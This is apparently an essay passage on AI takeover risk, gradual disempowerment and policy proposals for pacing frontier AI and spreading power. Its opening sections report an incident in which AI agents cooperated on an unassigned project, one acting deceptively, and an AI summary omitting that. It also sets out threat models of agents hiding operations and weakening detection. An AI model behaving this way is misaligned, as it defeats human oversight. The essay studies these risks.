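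Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. If the company kept giving the agents more of its work, they might come to control the company, and later the governments and armies that relied on its AI.

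A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called a similar chain of events "a coherent threat model" but "not a conclusion established by this incident". That seems right, but the attack does show that today's agents can cooperate in large numbers on a project nobody gave them, and that recognising something as wrong does not reliably stop them. This makes GPT-4o's answer about tumours less reassuring than Thorstad finds it.

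It doesn't show that the agents wanted power over people, or had any goal that would outlast the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. A superintelligence might understand its developers' intentions far better than these agents did, or it might be far better at hiding that it did not share them.

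### Checking what nobody understands

The investigation showed how hard it can be to check what AI has done. Reading the agents' messages and files at a rate of one per minute, eight hours a day, would take almost seven months of working days. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI to help them read. Most of that help came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes a footnote saying that one of the AI's summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR caught the omission and found no evidence that it was deliberate.

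Those records were mostly in readable English. A new kind of reactor or computer chip could be much harder to follow. According to *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The paper argues that this is essentially impossible with a superintelligence, partly because people would be competing with something faster and more strategic than they are. That argument depends on the system resisting, which Thorstad doubts. But even a perfectly obedient system could make control harder by designing technology that its owners did not understand.

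Suppose such a system designs a controller for the power grid, and engineers test it in 10,000 randomly chosen situations. If the controller fails dangerously in one situation in a million, the tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. An engineer who understood the design could look for the situations most likely to cause trouble. Without that understanding, the engineer would have to run far more tests, or ask another AI and decide whether to trust its answer.

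Repair would be difficult for the same reason. If the controller broke, the owner might have to ask the system that designed it for a replacement, even if the owner had begun to distrust that system. Refusing its help would get harder as hospitals, factories and water companies came to depend on the new grid. The owner could reject the next design, but would still be running the old one with nobody able to maintain it.

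People already rely on things they don't fully understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete explanation of how they work, because experience shows which doses are safe. Safety trials may be less reliable for a machine's inventions than for anaesthetics, because the machine might design its inventions to pass the trials. A computer can check some designs against a precise specification, as Lean checks proofs, but someone has to write the specification. The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had to ask whether it proved the right theorem, and engineers would similarly have to ask whether their specification covered everything a machine must not do.

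*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". In his scenario, trees and cats would still be there, but no one would understand finance, politics or science. This could happen even if no machine had hostile goals.

### Losing control without a rebellion

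Kulveit and colleagues call this slower route gradual disempowerment. They argue that people keep institutions working in their interests partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. Institutions also depend on people's labour, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Even the most brutal governments have needed people to grow food and carry out orders.

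The economy depends on people in a similar way. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for nearly 70% of GDP. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, mostly from working. Suppose machines raise output from 100 units to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%. Workers' total income would fall only from 60 units to 50, but everyone else's would rise from 40 to 950. Businesses would then have little reason to make what workers want to buy.

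Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people could still live well while losing influence. The disempowerment would become absolute if machines outcompeted people for land and energy, leaving some people unable to afford food or housing in a very rich economy.

People could lose control without anyone planning it. A company that waits for a person to approve every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and people have less reason to learn a skill if they expect machines to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make each AI system follow its designers' intentions, because even if every system did what its company wanted, the companies together could leave people with less and less say.

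Binder makes the same point about governments by comparing an automated state to one funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore their people. An automated state might need its people even less, because oil states still need human soldiers, whereas automated factories could supply drones and robots to guard the ruler. Binder also mentions horses, which worked in fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary.

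Unlike horses, people can vote, so they might keep their influence through law and elections even if nobody needed their work. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, putting much of the money into a public fund. Pensioners also do well in many democracies, even though most of them no longer work, because they vote in large numbers. Binder himself says that the outcome he describes is not inevitable, and that machines able to build drones could build houses and hospitals just as well.

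These examples are encouraging but don't fully test the argument. Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Courts and parliaments rely on officials and police to carry out their decisions, and machines might replace those people. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) is the first post on the blog of an OpenAI team that studies how to preserve individual rights and agency. It opens with a quotation from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" would be enough to restrain power.

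Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory of gradual disempowerment leaves out most of politics. The theory includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, as though people would do nothing as they lost power. Jedlička borrows the image of a new technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. They may organise, protest and change course. Fear of superintelligence could also cause serious social conflict before the technology exists.

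Some resistance has already begun. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Jedlička's objection makes it seem unlikely that people would lose control without resisting. But resistance would probably work best early, while workers could still strike and soldiers refuse orders. People who lost the vote after full automation would have very little to bargain with.

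### Should people hand over decisions on purpose?

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should voluntarily give up some control. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI makes better decisions than people, refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable deaths. If human drivers killed 40,000 people a year and machines would kill only 4,000, keeping human drivers would mean 36,000 more deaths a year.

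Mills quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, who leads strategic research at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

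Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...", and distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had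 not addressed his earlier remarks.

The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. Amodei, Wang and Altman all say publicly that people should stay in charge, and all their companies sell systems that take over more and more work. They also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, but enough small tasks can add up to governing. If AI drafts decisions on welfare claims and an official signs 500 of them in an eight-hour day, the official has less than a minute for each and can do little more than agree, even if the law requires a person to decide.

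Amodei accepts that some tasks need stricter limits, and he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps build the next generation of AI. Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's codebase by September. Its engineers can still read that code, but their supervision will be weaker if they only have time to check a small part of it.

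## What could keep power from settling in a few hands?

Most proposals for keeping power spread out try to control one of five things: who can use the best AI, whom it obeys, how fast it improves, who owns it, and how countries treat one another. Very few of these proposals are law. Nearly all need outsiders who can check what happens inside an AI company, and so far outsiders can do that only when the company lets them.

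### Selling whatever a company uses itself

Cotra would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally to any buyer. This would stop a company from keeping a far better model for its own research. Rivals could use the leader's best model to improve their own, and banks and defence ministries could use it to protect themselves. Cotra wants a third party to check that companies comply, because only someone with access to their computers could tell which models the staff were running.

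The main drawback is that dangerous abilities would go on sale too. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, including criminals, or stop using it.

A government might also forbid the sale. Fortune (2026) reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. To obey both such an order and Cotra's rule, OpenAI would have had to stop using the model itself. The rule would then slow research as well as spread access, which some people would welcome. But it would also stop a company from using an unreleased model to find flaws in its own security.

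A company could try to satisfy the rule by selling a version with filters against misuse. If that were enough, the company would keep the hacking ability for itself. Otherwise it would have to sell the unfiltered version, and the danger of misuse would return. Forethought's study of coups suggests a compromise, in which companies share their best systems with several stakeholders, perhaps including auditors, courts and competitors, instead of the whole public. Somebody would still have to choose the stakeholders, and in Project Glasswing the company chose them.

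Buyers also need computing power. Suppose a company runs a million copies of its best model for its own research and offers customers enough capacity to run ten thousand. It has obeyed the rule, but its research effort is still a hundred times that of all its customers together. The rule would have to cover capacity and price too, which would make it much harder to enforce.

### AI that obeys the law

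Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. If a chief executive told such a model to falsify the accounts or help plan a coup, it would refuse, as an honest accountant or soldier might. Companies would also need internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training the model differently. For example, they might require two departments to approve every change to its training.

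Forethought would add audits of AI models for hidden loyalties. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal model could not control all those systems.

Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a related goal, building AI that respects other countries' sovereignty, as an unsolved technical problem. Anyone who has a model's files can cheaply train its refusals away, so an auditor would have to check the copy in use as well as the one the company handed over. AI also helps to build its successors, so the refusals would have to carry over to each new generation. But it would be dangerous to make them impossible for later developers to remove, because people may need to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

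The law is a weaker protection than it sounds. If Anthropic is right that the law lags behind AI, a model trained only to obey the law might have carried out the surveillance that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon conduct. Judges also disagree with each other, so a model would need to know what to do while a case was under appeal.

Law-abiding AI would be a real obstacle to a takeover by a company, because a chief executive can't rewrite the criminal code. It would do less to stop a president who ignored the courts and whose party controlled the legislature.

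### Slowing the leaders down

Slower AI progress makes a lead of any given length less powerful, because the leader's systems improve less before rivals catch up. It also gives courts and legislatures time to notice what is happening.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text quoted in Mowshowitz's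 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' choice of whether to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 points if both slowed down, but only 1 if both raced, because racing causes accidents. If only one raced, it would gain 4 and the other would get nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1. A rule requiring both to slow down would give each of them 3.

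Dario Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI during 2026. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", but in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

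Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law with five parts. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
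- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or release models above certain levels of ability until their safety measures had improved to match.

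The waiting period acts directly on the intelligence explosion, because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose AI could build a successor twice as capable in two weeks (an invented figure), and that nothing useful happened during the wait:

| Wait | Time per generation | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 26 | 67 million times |
| 14 days | 28 days | 13 | 8,000 times |
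| 60 days | 74 days | 4.9 | 30 times |
| 90 days | 104 days | 3.5 | 11 times |

In practice, a company would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller. It might also improve its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

A Californian bill, SB 27, shows how hard it is to close such gaps. The bill, introduced in early December, would impose a waiting period and limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could spend on frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing SB 27* that both rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable, so a company could have a new model just below that threshold do its research. The rules would start in April 2027, but independent checks of the companies'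 figures would not begin until October 2028. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, still support it and hope it might provide an extra year, though they call that optimistic.

Anthropic has started a weaker version voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on more capable successors. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh adds that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

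Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had earlier told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's talk of slowing down was genuine. He put the chance of a slowdown at zero, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk did publicly back Amodei's September proposal within hours, but he gave up nothing by doing so. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it involves a sacrifice, although outsiders can't know what the schedule would otherwise have been.

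Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company also pushes them to race, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit. The charge is reasonable as a warning, because large firms can afford evaluators and licensed tests more easily than newcomers can. It fits the waiting period less well, because that rule would hold back whoever had the most capable model, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

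### What should a limit measure?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a series of limits and need adequate safeguards before passing each one. If every company stopped at the same limit, the leader would have to wait while the others caught up, which would also spread power.

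The companies would need a common measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 does as badly as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

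Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also found serious problems with it. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant, and loss misses all of that. Some of Kaplan's figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary:

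| OpenAI model | Loss (approximate) | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Likewise, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A company could also change its loss by adjusting the training material or the test format. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be riskier. He would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI.

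Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures, such as how a company divides its computing power, and recommends that embedded evaluators verify them. That breakdown would also help enforce Cotra's rule by showing how much computing power a company kept for itself. A combination of measures is harder to cheat than a single number, but it gives a company more to argue about when it reaches the limit.

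### When slowing down together may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. If carmakers secretly agreed to delay a better engine, drivers would pay the same price for worse cars. An agreement between AI companies to delay better models looks similar, even if the motive is safety.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. American courts generally protect competitors who campaign together for a law, so speeches and essays alone may be weak evidence of such an agreement. A private deal to postpone training runs would put the companies at much greater legal risk.

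A good motive might not make such a deal legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous and said that such arguments belonged in Congress.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

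They had good reason to hesitate. Antitrust law is one of the oldest protections against private power, and an exemption would let the few companies that might become too strong plan together. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits on its own, reduces the legal risk but makes it easier for a company to drop out. If Congress set the pace by law, the companies would not need an agreement.

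### Who should own the first superintelligence?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, an unfinished research note, describes how the first AGI project could become a government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide what the AI should do when its written principles are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion followed, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every country. It would then be up to the board whether to give that power back. The note describes this scenario as speculative and dependent on an explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project.

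A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can monitor it and take it over. But the government would then own the machines, after a hurried takeover that nobody had designed to keep power in check. A national project would start with more legitimacy than a company, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get a share.

In an international project, several governments could oppose a member that became authoritarian, which would make a single dictator less likely. But if the project included every important chip supplier and most of the strongest countries, outsiders could do little to oppose it, and it would be more likely to become a world government.

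The note favors a coalition of democracies, partly because many people elsewhere are open to authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%.

Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that a country couldn't gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The shares would partly reflect population, because with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. According to the note, however, fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

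The rules would also expire after some years, as they did at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Intelsat began in 1964 under temporary rules that gave the American member a majority, and permanent rules later reduced that member's share. A lead in satellites could not have helped the United States ignore the other members, but whoever controlled a superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate.

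### More rivals or more time?

Competition between several companies would keep one board from being in charge. Customers could switch suppliers, and rivals could expose one another's abuses. OpenAI says in its statement on human control that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But a company in a close race has little time for safety, because it can delay only until its rivals catch up. Cotra sees the same conflict between competition and safety, and also doubts that anyone could keep companies exactly level.

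Amodei estimates that the leading American company could spend a few months on extra safety work before another passed it. He also estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so if the American companies all slowed down together, they could perhaps spend that long on it. Any further delay would require China to slow down too, or the United States to accept losing its lead.

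A single project would have more time but no competitors. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five rushed companies has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is 41%. One unhurried project might reduce the risk to 5%, but its leaders could do what they liked with a working superintelligence. Real companies use similar training methods, so their failures would probably not be independent. Cotra warns that even the AI systems of opposing armies might cooperate against both governments.

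A shared pace could ease this conflict by keeping several companies in the race and giving them all more time. That makes pacing the most promising of these ideas, at least in theory. It would still need an authority strong enough to stop a company that broke the rules. A president who controlled that authority could halt one company's training and let a friendlier company continue, so courts and independent inspectors would need to restrain the authority.

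### Promises between countries

Other countries may fear an American lead even if American companies handle it carefully. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use superintelligence to threaten their survival, a strategy they call restraint. The aim is to make rivals feel safe enough not to attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on threats of sabotage.

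A rival would not need complete reassurance. Suppose its leaders see a 30% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that it would then use it against them. They face a 6% risk. If American promises halve the last figure, the risk falls to 3%, which might be low enough to make a war look foolish. (These figures are invented too.)

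A promise made today is hard to rely on because it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. The next president may have different aims, and the current one may change with so much power within reach. A country that breaks a public promise usually loses trust and allies, but one that dominates the world may not need either. Backing the promise with a large sacrifice helps surprisingly little, because an aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a peaceful one does. It would make the same sacrifice and then break its word.

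Patell and Guest think it more promising to put valuable assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its promise. The deposit would have to be enormous to remain significant as the economy grows. A trillion dollars is about 3% of what the United States produces in a year, but it would be about 0.1% after the economy doubled five times.

The United States could also try to make an attack impossible. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, or special chips could block certain abilities, though the chips might take several years to develop. Even AI that refused to design weapons could produce better materials, engines and batteries, all of which the armed forces could use.

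A rival would then have to verify two claims: that the AI systems it knows about are harmless, and that there are no others. The second is especially hard to verify. If a country had 10 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be as many as xAI's first Colossus supercomputer had when it opened. Inspectors who looked closely enough to be sure might also learn how to build the models, which is what the leader most wants to hide.

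Patell and Guest doubt that promises could reassure a rival that was certain America would win and be hostile. They think several measures together might reassure a rival that was unsure of both. Private ownership of the machines might not reassure a rival. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, so Beijing may not trust a promise that leaves the companies out.

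So far, little beyond diplomacy exists to keep power from settling in a few hands. In his November essay, Amodei praises the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, which Chinese leaders could easily read as preparation for dominance.

### What is law in December 2026?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws help outsiders find out what companies are doing, but they don't regulate the pace of AI development or who may own it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California enforces its law will influence policy well beyond the state.

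| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law | State rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reports; existing antitrust, liability and export control laws |
| Promised | Anthropic's 14-day wait, training delay and embedded evaluators; the White House commitment on internal controls and audits |
| Proposed | Amodei's five-part law, OpenAI's limits, SB 27, Cotra's two rules, an international AGI project, American restraint |

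Congress has several draft AI bills. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) describes a stronger Senate draft that would give companies a legal duty of care. In October, Democrats in both chambers offered further plans, including one that would make it easier to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

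The House and Senate drafts would both override state laws. The House draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI development. If Congress passed it before April 2027, California's waiting period might never begin, even if the state had adopted SB 27 by then. Amodei instead wants a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas, with companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness.
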